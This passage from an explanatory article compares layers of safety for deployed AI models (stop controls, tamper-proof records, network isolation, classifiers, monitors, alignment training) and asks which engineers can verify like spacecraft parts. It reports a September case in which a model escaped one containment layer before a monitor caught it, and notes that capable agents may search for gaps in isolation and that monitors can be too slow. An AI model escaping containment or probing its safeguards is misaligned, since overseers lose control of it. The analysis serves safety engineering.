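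The replay is the weaker evidence, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what had happened. In the September case, one layer really failed and another detected the failure, but a monitor that caught only half of such escapes would have a 50% chance of catching a single one. Monitors also have to act in time. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and its staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. That is fast enough for an attack that takes a day to develop, but the office agent could send out a file of customer records in seconds, so its monitor would have to hold each transfer until the check was complete.

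The reply also depends on the other layers staying as strong as before. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that as models improve, the companies that build on them will trust them more and cut back on checks outside the model. Adding a layer can then make a product less safe.

### Branches that engineers could verify like spacecraft parts

Some parts of a deployed product come close to meeting the four conditions for decomposition, and others work only through the model.

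| Part | Can engineers verify it as they would an actuator? | How it depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Control that stops the model | Yes, against a fixed time limit | Very little |
| Records that nobody can alter | Yes, by inspection and test | Very little |
| Permissions and network isolation | Mostly | A more capable model may find gaps that earlier tests missed |
| Input and output classifiers | Partly: testers can run them alone, but nobody can fully specify "harmful" | A new model may write answers unlike those in the tests |
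| Monitors that read the model's activity or reasoning | No | Retraining the model changes what they read |
| Written instructions | No | They have an effect only if the model follows them |
| Alignment training | No | It changes the model's own weights |

OpenAI's stop control is the closest to a spacecraft part. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a system called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the computers that run the models, so research projects don't each have to provide their own off switch. An engineer can time how long it takes to stop a model, and the result should still hold for the next model if that model cannot interfere with those computers. But someone has to decide to use the control, and that decision usually depends on a monitor.

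Network isolation is ordinary software with a clear requirement, but its tests do not carry over to a new model as easily. Unlike a rocket's pump, a capable agent under pressure to finish a task may search for weaknesses in the parts around it. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack its isolation systems to find gaps first. After the escape in September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome, although the monitors had worked. Isolation may also come to depend on AI, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model and the contained one came from the same training run, they would probably have the same weaknesses.

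How much a safety claim can rely on the conventional parts depends on the kind of harm. The office agent can leak customer records only by sending them across a network boundary, so engineers can rely mainly on controls at that boundary rather than on the model. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the text itself is harmful. Permissions and network rules do not prevent this, and a stop control would act only after the patient had read the answer. That leaves the model's training and the classifiers that process the same text, so a claim about bad advice can be only as strong as the evidence about those learned parts and how often they fail together.
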